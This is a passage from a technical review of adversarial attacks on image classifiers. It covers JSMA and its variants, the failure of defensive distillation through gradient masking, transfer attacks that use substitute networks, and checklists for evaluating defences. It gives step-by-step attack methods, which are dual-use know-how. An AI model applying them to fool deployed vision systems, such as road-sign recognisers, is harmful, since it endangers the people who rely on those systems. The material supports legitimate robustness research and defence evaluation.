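The original results already contained a hint that the softmax had saturated. Papernot and colleagues measured confidence on CIFAR-10 by averaging the probability of the predicted class over all the test images, counting each misclassified image as zero. At a temperature of 20, this average was 81.06%, and the network's accuracy was 81.39%. Its average confidence in its correct answers was therefore about 99.6%. Papernot and colleagues counted this higher confidence as a benefit of the defence.

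### Repairing the attack with a division

The main repair in Carlini and Wagner's July paper is to divide the logits by the distillation temperature before applying softmax:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Z(x)}{T}\right)$$

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so $\hat F$ gives every image the same label as the distilled network. An attacker can therefore follow the gradients of $\hat F$, and any adversarial example that fools it also fools the distilled network. In the example, dividing by 100 restores logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the derivative of 0.86.

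They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. In each round, the attack changes the pixel with the largest value of

$$2\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the second term is always zero, and the score is twice the derivative of the target's probability. In exact arithmetic, it ranks pixels with positive derivatives in the same order as the original product. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless report slightly better results with the difference. The difference avoids squaring small numbers and can still choose a pixel when none has a positive derivative, but they don't say whether either property explains the improvement. Searching single pixels instead of pairs did not lower the success rate, which makes sense because pairs have no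 advantage when the score comes from probabilities.

On a network distilled at a temperature of 100, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at other tested temperatures between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The attack did better on the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they designed the repairs for distilled networks. They conclude only that distillation made the network no more secure.

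Wiyatno and Xu didn't use this repair in their own tests because they didn't want to assume that the attacker knows about the defence. But a white-box attacker hardly needs to know about it, because they can see the size of the logits, and dividing by any number that brings the logits back to an ordinary range would stop the gradients from vanishing.

### Whether the logit version fails too

The vanishing gradients affect only the probability version, because a computer can store logits in the hundreds, and their derivatives, without difficulty. But Carlini and Wagner say that the logit version also fails on distilled networks, for a different reason.

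Their explanation builds on the flaw described earlier, that the logit score gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. Distillation makes all the logits larger. They argue that this magnifies the flaw, so that slight variations in the logits of very unlikely classes can stop the attack from making any change.

Larger logits alone cannot have this effect. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every derivative by 100 and every score by 10,000. The signs of the derivatives stay the same, so the same features pass. In the five-feature example, feature 2 would score 40,000 instead of 4 and feature 1 30,000 instead of 3, so the attack would still choose feature 2. For the logit version to fail only on the distilled network, distillation would also have to change how the derivatives of different classes compare. That is possible, because the second network learns its own weights,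 but Carlini and Wagner report only the overall size of the logits.

Wiyatno and Xu found that the logit version succeeded on almost every image. They distilled networks at temperatures of 1 and 100, where a temperature of 1 provides no defence, and attacked both:

| Images | Output used | Direction | Success, $T=1$ | Features changed, $T=1$ | Success, $T=100$ | Features changed, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
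| MNIST | probabilities | raising | 100% | 17.9 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| MNIST | logits | raising | 100% | 52.0 | 100% | 37.1 |
| MNIST | logits | lowering | 99.1% | 44.5 | 98.7% | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | probabilities | raising | 100% | 15.5 | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | logits | raising | 100% | 42.2 | 100% | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | logits | lowering | 100% | 54.3 | 100% | 59.8 |

On MNIST, the logit version needed to change fewer features at a temperature of 100 than at 1. The probability version failed almost completely, as it had in the original experiments. In the rare cases where it succeeded, it changed only two or three features on average, so those images were probably close to a decision boundary, where the softmax had not saturated.

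The two groups' protocols are hard to compare because Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for the logit version on distilled networks. They state that all the earlier attacks fail and that JSMA's success fell rapidly as temperature rose when they reran it, but they don't say which version they ran. Wiyatno and Xu attacked every test image the network had classified correctly, set no limit on the number of rounds and counted only the easiest target for each image.

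Counting only the easiest target could make a large difference. An attack that reaches one of the nine wrong digits on every image scores 100% by this measure, even if it fails on the other eight and so succeeds in only 11% of all attempts. The lack of a limit on changed pixels matters less. Since the raising attack on MNIST changed 37.1 pixels on average, at least two-thirds of the images must have stayed within the original limit of 112, again counting only the easiest target.

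Neither paper gives results for the logit version on a distilled network across all nine targets with the 112-pixel limit, so it can't be compared directly with the 2015 figures. Papernot's group had switched from logits to probabilities for the 2015 tests. If the logit version also does well across all nine targets within that limit, the switch caused the 0.45% result, and the attack would have needed no repair.

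### Attacks that found what JSMA missed

The dispute over the logit version leaves open how many changes a distilled network can withstand when the attack is a good one. Carlini and Wagner tested this with their own $L_0$ attack, which works by eliminating pixels. It succeeded every time on both kinds of network, and these are the average numbers of pixels it changed:

| Images | Choice of target | Ordinary network | Distilled network, $T=100$ |
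|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 8.5 | 10 |
| MNIST | random | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | hardest | 33 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 24 | 29 |

The distilled networks needed between 9% and 25% more changes than the undistilled ones. Carlini and Wagner describe this as almost no added value. Some or all of the difference could be ordinary variation between trained networks, since Carlini and Wagner compare only one network of each kind per dataset.

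They then trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with their $L_2$ attack. The correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, or almost none. Adversarial examples therefore stayed about as close as the temperature rose, and JSMA's success rate had fallen because JSMA got worse at finding them.

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. To make the examples more likely to transfer, they required the target class's logit on the ordinary network to exceed every other logit by a margin $\kappa$. Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary networks once $\kappa$ reached about 20, and to the distilled network once it reached 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder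 but did not prevent it.

### What the defenders replied

In their first response, the defenders tested a different attack. Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (19 July 2016) applied the fast gradient sign method to all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing every pixel by up to 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at a temperature of 100. The paper repeats the 0.45% figure for JSMA and does not mention Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack.

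This is weak evidence of robustness, because the fast gradient sign method takes only one step. Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack reached a random target on every distilled digit, with a largest pixel change of 0.18 on average. The faster method therefore missed adversarial examples well within the allowed distance of 0.3. Dividing the logits by the temperature makes JSMA work again on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still fails after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

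In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) concede that attackers can evade the original defence by transferring examples from an undefended network or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attribute the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking and acknowledge that the original method had numerical instabilities. They still list JSMA among the attacks that distillation stops, although the July 2016 paper had shown that JSMA succeeds against it once the attacker divides the logits.

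Their revised method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. To label the training images, they run the first network about 20 times on each one, switching off a random selection of its neurons each time, and measure how much the logits vary. If $\sigma(x)$ is the variance for image $x$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest variance for any training image, the second network's label for $x$ is

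$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.9, an image with half the largest variance gets a label of 0.55 for its correct digit and 0.45 for the outlier class, while the image with the largest variance gets 0.1 and 0.9. The training loss also includes a term that depends on the gap between the correct digit's logit and the largest other logit, to help defend against very small changes.

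On MNIST, the revised network either recovered the correct digit or flagged an outlier for a large share of the JSMA and fast-gradient examples with an $L_2$ distance below 4. An attack that turns black pixels white reaches that distance after changing 16 pixels, half the number JSMA needed on average in the original experiments. At larger distances the protection weakened, and the optimisation attack could still succeed at some settings. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, which means about 70% more mistakes.

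This time Papernot and McDaniel also tested for gradient masking. They made adversarial examples on substitute networks, some defended and some not, and tried them on the revised network. If the defence were only masking its gradients, these examples should have worked much better than a direct attack. They worked about as well, which supports their view that the new version is less prone to masking, though they call the evaluation preliminary.

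*Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of defences, no longer counts defensive distillation as a reliable defence on its own, but credits it with insights into the importance of smooth decision boundaries. Carlini and Wagner's measurements give little reason to think distillation smoothed anything, since the very small derivatives came from very large logits and the distance to the nearest adversarial examples did not grow with temperature.

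### How researchers now check for masked gradients

In their July paper, Carlini and Wagner advise finding out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. JSMA was never guaranteed to find the best change, so stopping it was little evidence that a defence would stop other attacks. In their longer paper, they ask defenders to run a strong attack directly on the protected network and to show that high-confidence examples from an unprotected network don't transfer to the protected one.

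*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) expanded these recommendations into a checklist, but cautioned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that a useless defence could satisfy all of them. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies the checklist to its own defence. The checklist includes attacks designed for the particular defence, a plot of success rate against the size of the allowed change, and a check that such attacks do better than black-box attacks and brute-force search. It also advises against relying on the fast gradient sign method, the only attack in the defenders' July 2016 reply.

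Researchers can also check for masking by looking at the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) measures the size of the loss gradient for each image and compares the slope it predicts with the slope measured over a small step in the same direction. For the defence it proposes, the median gradient size is 1.67 and the two slopes agree closely. The first measurement would have revealed the average derivatives below $10^{-40}$ on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. The comparison of slopes might have missed them, because a saturated softmax can return the same rounded output before and after a small step, giving a measured slope of zero that agrees with a gradient of zero.

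Comparing different kinds of attack remains one of the clearest tests for gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image before classifying it. One of them resists attacks that use its own gradients but fails against black-box attacks and attacks that use substitute gradients, which is the pattern that masking produces. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), testing new defences with AutoAttack, a standard method that can expose masked gradients, has become an unwritten rule.

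The numerical fault that defeated JSMA also occurs in networks trained without distillation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers trained on voting data, whose two output probabilities are often exactly 1 and 0. Some of these networks then return zero gradients and look more robust than they are. The paper traces the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and avoids it by changing the attack's loss function. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, lists gradient masking as a recurring cause of invalid defence evaluations. It finds no single procedure that handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

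## Versions without a target, in both directions, and with weighted scores

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and decide in advance whether to raise or lower features, and the logit score gives every rival class equal weight. Wiyatno and Xu removed the first two restrictions in 2018, and Combey and colleagues changed the weights in 2020. Their versions keep the original loop and change one part at a time.

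### Lowering the true class

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can lower the true class's output instead of raising a chosen class's output. Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted JSMA does this by swapping the two saliency maps. To raise features, the attacker uses the decreasing map, with the true class $y$ in place of the target. A feature scores above zero on that map if raising it lowers $y$'s output and raises the other classes' total. To lower features, the attacker uses the increasing map for $y$. The attack stops when the classifier outputs any class other than $y$.

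According to a comment in the JSMA code of adversarial-attacks-pytorch, the attack can't run without a target because it has no loss function to move the image away from its original class. Swapping the saliency maps lets the attack run without a target or a loss function.

In the earlier four-feature example, the true class is A and the rivals are T and C. Feature f2 lowers A by 0.5 and raises T and C by 2.6 in total, so its non-targeted logit score is 1.30. Feature f1 scores 0.81, and f3 and f4 score zero because they lower the rivals' total. A single-feature search using these scores chooses f2 and succeeds after one change, while the targeted search on logits needed two.

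When the non-targeted version uses probabilities, the score is again a square, here of the derivative of the true class's probability, so the attack picks the feature that lowers this probability fastest.

### Searching every class in both directions

Wiyatno and Xu's maximal JSMA also leaves the direction open. In each round it scores every pair of features for every class, including the true one, and takes the highest score overall. For a class $c$ and a pair $(p,q)$, it computes the two sums $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, but only requires them to have opposite signs. The sign of $\alpha$ then sets the direction in which both features move:

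$$\theta' = \begin{cases} -\operatorname{sign}(\alpha)\,\theta & \text{if } c = y \\ \operatorname{sign}(\alpha)\,\theta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack raises both features in a pair if doing so would increase a wrong class's output, and lowers both if raising them would decrease that output. For the true class it does the opposite. It can't raise one feature in a pair and lower the other in the same round.

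With small steps, the attack could alternately raise and lower the same feature indefinitely. To prevent this, a history vector $\eta$ records the direction of each feature's latest change. When a feature moves against its recorded direction, the attack applies the change, then removes the feature from the search set, so no feature can reverse more than once. With $\theta = 1$ the history vector has no effect, because every selected feature goes straight to the end of its range and leaves the search set.

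The published pseudocode can loop forever when the attacker also caps each feature's total change. A feature that has reached the cap stays in the search set unless it is also at 0 or 1. If the attack selects two such features, the image doesn't change, so the next round selects them again. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of rounds, so their own program presumably handles this case differently.

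### What the extra freedom gains

Wiyatno and Xu tested these attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grey images of clothing in ten classes. Their undistilled networks classified 99.53%, 84.53% and 92.38% of the test images correctly, and they attacked only those images. All five attacks used probabilities and full steps, and all succeeded at least 99.9% of the time:

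| Attack | MNIST, features changed | MNIST, $L_2$ | Fashion-MNIST, features changed | Fashion-MNIST, $L_2$ | CIFAR-10, features changed | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising | 16.9 | 3.26 | 17.0 | 3.17 | 15.0 | 2.24 |
| Targeted, lowering | 18.5 | 3.30 | 31.1 | 2.89 | 16.6 | 1.59 |
| Non-targeted, raising | 17.6 | 3.35 | 18.8 | 3.27 | 17.5 | 2.36 |
| Non-targeted, lowering | 19.7 | 3.44 | 33.2 | 2.99 | 19.6 | 1.68 |
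| Maximal | 14.9 | 3.04 | 18.7 | 3.42 | 17.4 | 2.16 |

The targeted rows count only the easiest class for each image, and an attacker can find that class only by running the targeted attack against all nine wrong classes. The non-targeted attack gets within 0.7 to 3 features of the same result in a single run, so it is a good choice for an attacker who doesn't care which wrong class the model predicts.

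On MNIST, Maximal JSMA changes the fewest features, 2.7 fewer than the non-targeted raising attack. On the other two datasets, it changes only 0.1 fewer. Wiyatno and Xu conclude that it inherits the performance benefits of all the other versions, but the table supports this only for MNIST. The advantage may be larger there because the digits are white strokes on black, so erasing part of a stroke and drawing a new part both help, and only the maximal attack can do both.

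A greedy search can do worse when it has more options. On CIFAR-10, the maximal attack could have made every move of the best targeted attack, yet it changed 2.4 more features on average. It picks the highest-scoring move in each round, so it may move towards a different class from one round to the next.

With steps of 0.1 and each feature's change capped at 0.5, the maximal attack again has a clear advantage only on MNIST, where it changes 31.5 features, compared with 36.5 for the non-targeted raising attack and 41.6 for the targeted one. On the other two datasets, its count is within 0.3 features of the targeted raising attack's. The cap hurts the lowering attacks most. On MNIST, the non-targeted lowering attack succeeds only 54.2% of the time, probably because the attacker can no longer turn a white stroke black.

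The choice between logits and probabilities matters more than either kind of freedom. Wiyatno and Xu compared the two outputs on the networks that they had retrained at a temperature of 1, which gives no protection. These are the average numbers of changed features:

| Attack | MNIST, logits | MNIST, probabilities | Fashion-MNIST, logits | Fashion-MNIST, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities |
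|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising | 52.0 | 17.9 | 45.1 | 17.5 | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted, raising | 20.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 22.6 | 18.6 |
| Maximal | 15.3 | 14.1 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 19.1 |

On logits, the targeted attack changes about twice as many features as the non-targeted one, even when only its easiest target class is counted. This is probably because the targeted score weights all non-target classes equally. The target class mainly has to overtake the true class, but the true class contributes only one of the nine terms in the sum over non-target classes. In the non-targeted score, one of the two factors depends only on the true class, so the eight irrelevant classes can't outweigh it.

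On clothing images and photographs, the maximal attack on logits does worse than the non-targeted attack. It can pick a pair because it strongly affects a class whose score is far behind, and using logits does not reduce the weight given to that class.

### Weighting each rival by its probability

Combey and colleagues address the equal weighting directly. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each rival's derivative by the rival's current probability. The weights come from the derivative of $\log F_t$ given earlier, which can be written as

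$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1-F_t)\,a_i - b_i^W, \qquad b_i^W = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the derivative of the target's logit, as in the original score. The target's probability rises quickly when $a_i$ is large and positive and $b_i^W$ is large and negative. Weighted JSMA puts these two quantities into the original form:

$$S^W_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i^W > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i^W| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

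A small enough step in any feature with a positive score now raises the target's probability, which the original conditions on logits don't guarantee.

In the four-feature example, the logits of 3, 1 and 0 give A, T and C probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With T as the target, the scores become:

| Feature | Effect on T | Weighted effect on A and C | Original score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
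| f1 | +0.9 | −0.76 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| f2 | +2.0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.79 |
| f3 | −0.2 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| f4 | +0.5 | −0.19 | 1.25 | 0.09 |

C has a weight of only 0.042, so changes to it barely affect the scores. As a result, f2 moves to first place, f4 falls from first to third, and changing f2 alone is enough.

Pair search still makes an unnecessary second change, but it chooses f1 and f2 instead of f2 and f4. The weighted scores also put all six pairs in order of T's gain on A, which the original scores did not do.

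The weighted score still rejects f3, because raising f3 lowers T's logit by 0.2. But raising f3 also lowers A's logit by 1.5, so it makes T more probable. The derivative of $\log F_t$ is 1.11 for f3 and only 0.63 for f4, yet the score accepts f4. Combey and colleagues use this derivative to justify their score but don't rank features by it. Ranking by it would give the same order as the probability version of JSMA, with no products or sign conditions.

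### Allowing for the room a feature has left

Taylor JSMA, also from Combey and colleagues, changes the slopes as well as the weights. It multiplies each derivative by the distance between the feature's value and the end of its range. When the attack raises features between 0 and 1, the two quantities become

$$\alpha_i = (1-x_i)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = (1-x_i)\sum_{k \neq t} F_k\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

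The name comes from Taylor expansion, which estimates the change in a function as its slope times the step size. For an attack that lowers features, the step size is $x_i$ instead of $1-x_i$.

Because the distance appears in both factors, a single feature's Taylor score is $(1-x_i)^2$ times its weighted score. The two scores are identical in the example because every feature starts at 0. If f2 had started at 0.6, with the same logits and slopes, it could rise by only 0.4, and its Taylor score would fall from 0.79 to 0.13. The attack would then begin with f1, which is the better first move because it would increase T relative to A by 1.8, compared with only 1.0 for f2.

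### Results with a target

Combey and colleagues compared the two new scores with the original on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using pair search and full steps. They aimed each correctly classified image at all nine wrong classes and allowed 56 rounds, or 112 changed features, on both collections. These are the results for test images:

| Attack | MNIST, success | MNIST, features changed | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, features changed |
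|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

On training images, the success rates were within 1.3 percentage points of these.

The weights account for most of the improvement, and the distance term adds a little more. On MNIST, the original attack fails almost ten times as often as the Taylor version. If every failure used all 112 changes, the average number of changes over all MNIST attempts would be about 53 for the original attack, 40 for the weighted version and 37 for the Taylor version.

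The most effective attack varies from image to image. For many images, the weighted attack needs fewer rounds than the Taylor attack. The original attack sometimes does better than the new ones, but by a smaller margin. On MNIST, the average difference is under 10 features when the original attack changes fewer features than a new attack, and over 17 when it changes more.

The size of the advantage depends on the network. On the less accurate MNIST network, the original attack succeeded 96.7% of the time and both new versions exceeded 99.5%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with about 10 on the more accurate network. Combey and colleagues say they preferred the more accurate one partly because it showed a greater advantage for their attacks.

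A bigger weakness is that these tests leave out the probability version of JSMA. Combey and colleagues define JSMA with logits and use that version as their baseline. But in Wiyatno and Xu's tests, switching the targeted attack from logits to probabilities cut the number of changes on MNIST from 52.0 to 17.9. The weighted attack could therefore clearly improve on the logit version but offer little over the probability version.

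### Fewer rounds, not cheaper ones

The new scores make the attacks faster by reducing the number of rounds. Each round still computes the full set of derivatives and searches all the pairs, and the weights add a few multiplications.

The MNIST timings fit this explanation well. If every failed attempt takes the full 56 rounds, the success rates and averages above give about 26.6 rounds per attempt for the original attack, 20.2 for the weighted one and 18.3 for the Taylor one. The weighted attack should then be 1.32 times as fast as the original, and the Taylor attack 1.46 times as fast. When images were attacked one at a time, the measured speeds were 1.28 and 1.42 times the original's.

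It also explains why the advantage disappears in batches, which run until their slowest attempt finishes. Even the Taylor attack fails about 13 times in 1,000, so a batch of 1,000 will almost always run for all 56 rounds, whichever score it uses.

### Road signs without a target

For untargeted attacks, Combey and colleagues used GTSRB, the collection of road signs in 43 classes. They applied their weights to Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted and maximal attacks, and applied the distance term only to the non-targeted one. A maximal Taylor attack would need a different distance for each direction, and they left it out to keep the code simple. They attacked the first 1,000 test images, again with a limit of 112 changed features, on a network with 95.83% test accuracy:

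| Attack | Success | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

The maximal weighted attack has the highest success rate. It changes only about two more features than Carlini and Wagner's attack and takes about a fortieth of the time. But each round takes roughly ten times as long as a round of the non-targeted weighted attack, because the maximal attack scores all 43 classes in both directions.

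The reported time for non-targeted JSMA looks wrong, or at least doesn't reflect the score. Combey and colleagues report that the Taylor version is up to 5.4 times faster, but by the same calculation as before, it should need only about a third fewer rounds, which would make it 1.5 times as fast. Each round of non-targeted JSMA must have taken about 3.6 times as long as a round of either new version, although its formula is simpler. Wiyatno and Xu's code wasn't available, so Combey and colleagues wrote their own version, and a slower implementation may explain the difference. The weighted and Taylor times, by contrast, differ by about as much as their numbers of rounds do.

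As printed, the pseudocode for the maximal weighted attack also excludes every feature that starts at either end of its range. This does little harm on photographs, but on MNIST it would stop the attack from changing any of the black background. Combey and colleagues ran the maximal attacks only on road signs.

### Attacking through a substitute

All these attacks need the network's derivatives. Combey and colleagues attacked a road-sign network without them, assuming that the attacker can submit images and see only the predicted label. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute network, attacks the substitute with full access, and then tries the altered images on the original network. To enlarge the substitute's training set, the attacker shifts existing images in directions given by the substitute's Jacobian and uses the original network to label the results. The attacker needs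 no more labels once the substitute is trained.

A substitute copies the original imperfectly, so an image that only just fools the first may not fool the second. Combey and colleagues therefore didn't stop when the substitute's label changed. They changed a fixed share of the features in every image, from 1% (about 30 features) to 5% (about 154). This table shows how often the altered images fooled the substitute and how often they fooled the original network:

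| Attack | Output used | Substitute, 1% changed | Original, 1% changed | Substitute, 5% changed | Original, 5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | logits | 65.9% | 43.0% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Non-targeted JSMA | probabilities | 75.3% | 48.1% | 98.5% | 76.3% |
| Non-targeted weighted | logits | 75.4% | 46.5% | 98.7% | 73.6% |
| Non-targeted weighted | probabilities | 77.1% | 44.8% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
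| Non-targeted Taylor | logits | 78.6% | 48.2% | 99.9% | 77.9% |
| Non-targeted Taylor | probabilities | 80.1% | 50.3% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Maximal JSMA | logits | 37.0% | 31.8% | 83.5% | 72.7% |
| Maximal JSMA | probabilities | 77.0% | 45.4% | 100% | 72.3% |
| Maximal weighted | logits | 40.7% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 68.4% |
| Maximal weighted | probabilities | 77.4% | 43.4% | 100% | 72.1% |

The Taylor attacks transfer best. Fooling the substitute more often doesn't guarantee better transfer, since the maximal attacks on probabilities fool it every time at 5% but transfer less often than plain non-targeted JSMA on the same output. Combey and colleagues give no figures for randomly chosen features, and saturating 154 of those might fool the original network fairly often, so it's hard to say how much of the success at 5% comes from the saliency map.

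The substitute results also provide the comparison missing from the targeted tests, though only for non-targeted attacks. At 1%, switching non-targeted JSMA from logits to probabilities raises its success on the substitute from 65.9% to 75.3%. Adding weights to the logit version instead has almost the same effect, raising success to 75.4%, but the probability version transfers slightly better. The distance term adds a few points with either output, so it seems to provide a benefit that switching to probabilities can't.

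The maximal attacks do very badly on logits here, fooling the substitute at 1% about half as often as on probabilities. This fits the earlier explanation that they aim for classes that score far below the top one, since there are many more of those in a set of 43 classes than in a set of ten.

### Retraining on each attack's images

A better attack might also produce better training images for a defender. Combey and colleagues ran all three targeted attacks on each of their three retrained MNIST networks:

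| Extra training images | JSMA succeeds | Weighted succeeds | Taylor succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| From JSMA | 77.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| From weighted JSMA | 77.6% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| From Taylor JSMA | 76.4% | 86.2% | 87.4% |

The stronger attacks don't produce better training images. The weighted and Taylor attacks succeed least often on the network trained on images from the original JSMA. Combey and colleagues still recommend the images from the new attacks, citing the number of changes needed, which differs by only a few features.

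Each row covers only one network, so none of these rankings is secure. Success rates for the same attack differed by more than nine points between the two ordinary MNIST networks, a larger gap than any between the retrained networks.

### Later changes to the score

*FastJSMA* changes the score to avoid the pair search. It adds up two gradients, one that mainly suppresses the current class and one that excites all the others, and changes single pixels in order of the total. The suppression gradient also includes a candidate class $c$ that the attack tries to raise. With a squared-error loss, for example, it is proportional to

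$$\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i} - \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $y$ the current class and $N$ the number of classes. The attack gives this gradient $N$ times as much weight as the other, so the score depends mostly on the contest between two classes. Like the weighted score, it largely ignores classes that are out of the running. But it is a difference instead of a product, so a feature no longer has to meet two conditions. The paper describes the result as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's score, which it isn't.

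The tests compared it with non-targeted and weighted JSMA on a deeper network, ResNet18, with a limit of eight changes per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, microseconds per image | CIFAR-100, success | CIFAR-100, microseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| *FastJSMA* | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
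| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The new attack matches non-targeted JSMA while taking about 3% as long on CIFAR-10 and 1% as long on CIFAR-100, but the weighted attack fools more images than either. On ImageNet, the other two attacks ran out of memory, while the new attack fooled the network on 54.89% of images by changing 196 pixels, or 0.39% of each image.

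Part of the attack's success rate comes from trying several candidate classes in turn and keeping the first that works. With a single candidate, it succeeds only 35.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, well below non-targeted JSMA. Much of the attack's speed may come from computing the gradients only once per candidate. Its running time hardly changes between 2 and 50 altered pixels, which would be surprising if it recomputed the gradients after every change, as JSMA does.

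The paper's review of earlier work lists three more refinements, JSMA++, one-pixel JSMA and adaptive JSMA. It cites papers on transferability, the one-pixel attack and a query-based attack as their sources, so those names are not a reliable way to find the relevant literature.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines several of these ideas in its pixel score. It uses the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and ignores the remaining classes. For each colour channel, it multiplies the size of the margin's slope by how far the channel can still move in the direction that lowers the margin, then sums over the channels. The sum is the predicted fall in the margin if every channel moves as far as it can, with some channels possibly raised and others lowered.

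The paper then tested such predictions by changing each candidate pixel partway through a search and comparing the predicted change in the margin with the real one. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. Multiplying a slope by the available room corrects for the length of the step but still assumes that the slope is constant along it. If the slope can change by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the error for a pixel with $C$ channels can be as large as $\lambda C/2$.

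Changing the highest-scoring pixels can even work against the attack. On two of the ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the top 0.1% of pixels had a predicted margin change of −0.07 to −0.08, but changing them raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. These measurements come from searches that had already changed many pixels, so the scores may be more reliable at the start of an attack, when JSMA makes most of its changes on digits. The sign of the slope was more reliable than its size. On the nine resistant CIFAR-10 networks, setting each channel by the sign of its slope gave the best of the eight possible extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

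## Greedy searches that remove or reconsider features

With full steps, JSMA never reverses a change. Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel allowed to change and excluding pixels one at a time until it can no longer succeed. Later attacks add pixels first, then drop or swap some of them.

### Starting with every pixel

The elimination attack repeatedly runs Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack, which searches for a nearby image that the network assigns to the target class $t$. The $L_2$ attack minimises

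$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

Here $f$ is how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit, or zero once the target's logit is the largest. The constant $c$ weights $f$ relative to the size of the change. Unlike JSMA's logit score, $f$ uses only these two logits.

The full attack has four steps:

1. Put every pixel in the allowed set.
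2. Run the $L_2$ attack, changing only allowed pixels. If it fails, stop and return the last successful image.
3. Compute $g$, the gradient of $f$ at the altered image.
4. Multiply each allowed pixel's slope $g_i$ by its change $\delta_i$, freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value, and return to step 2.

The product estimates how much a pixel's change has reduced the deficit. A pixel that moved by 0.5 where the slope's size is 0.2 contributed about 0.1, while one that moved by 0.1 where the slope's size is 3 contributed about 0.3. The attack freezes the first pixel because it contributed less.

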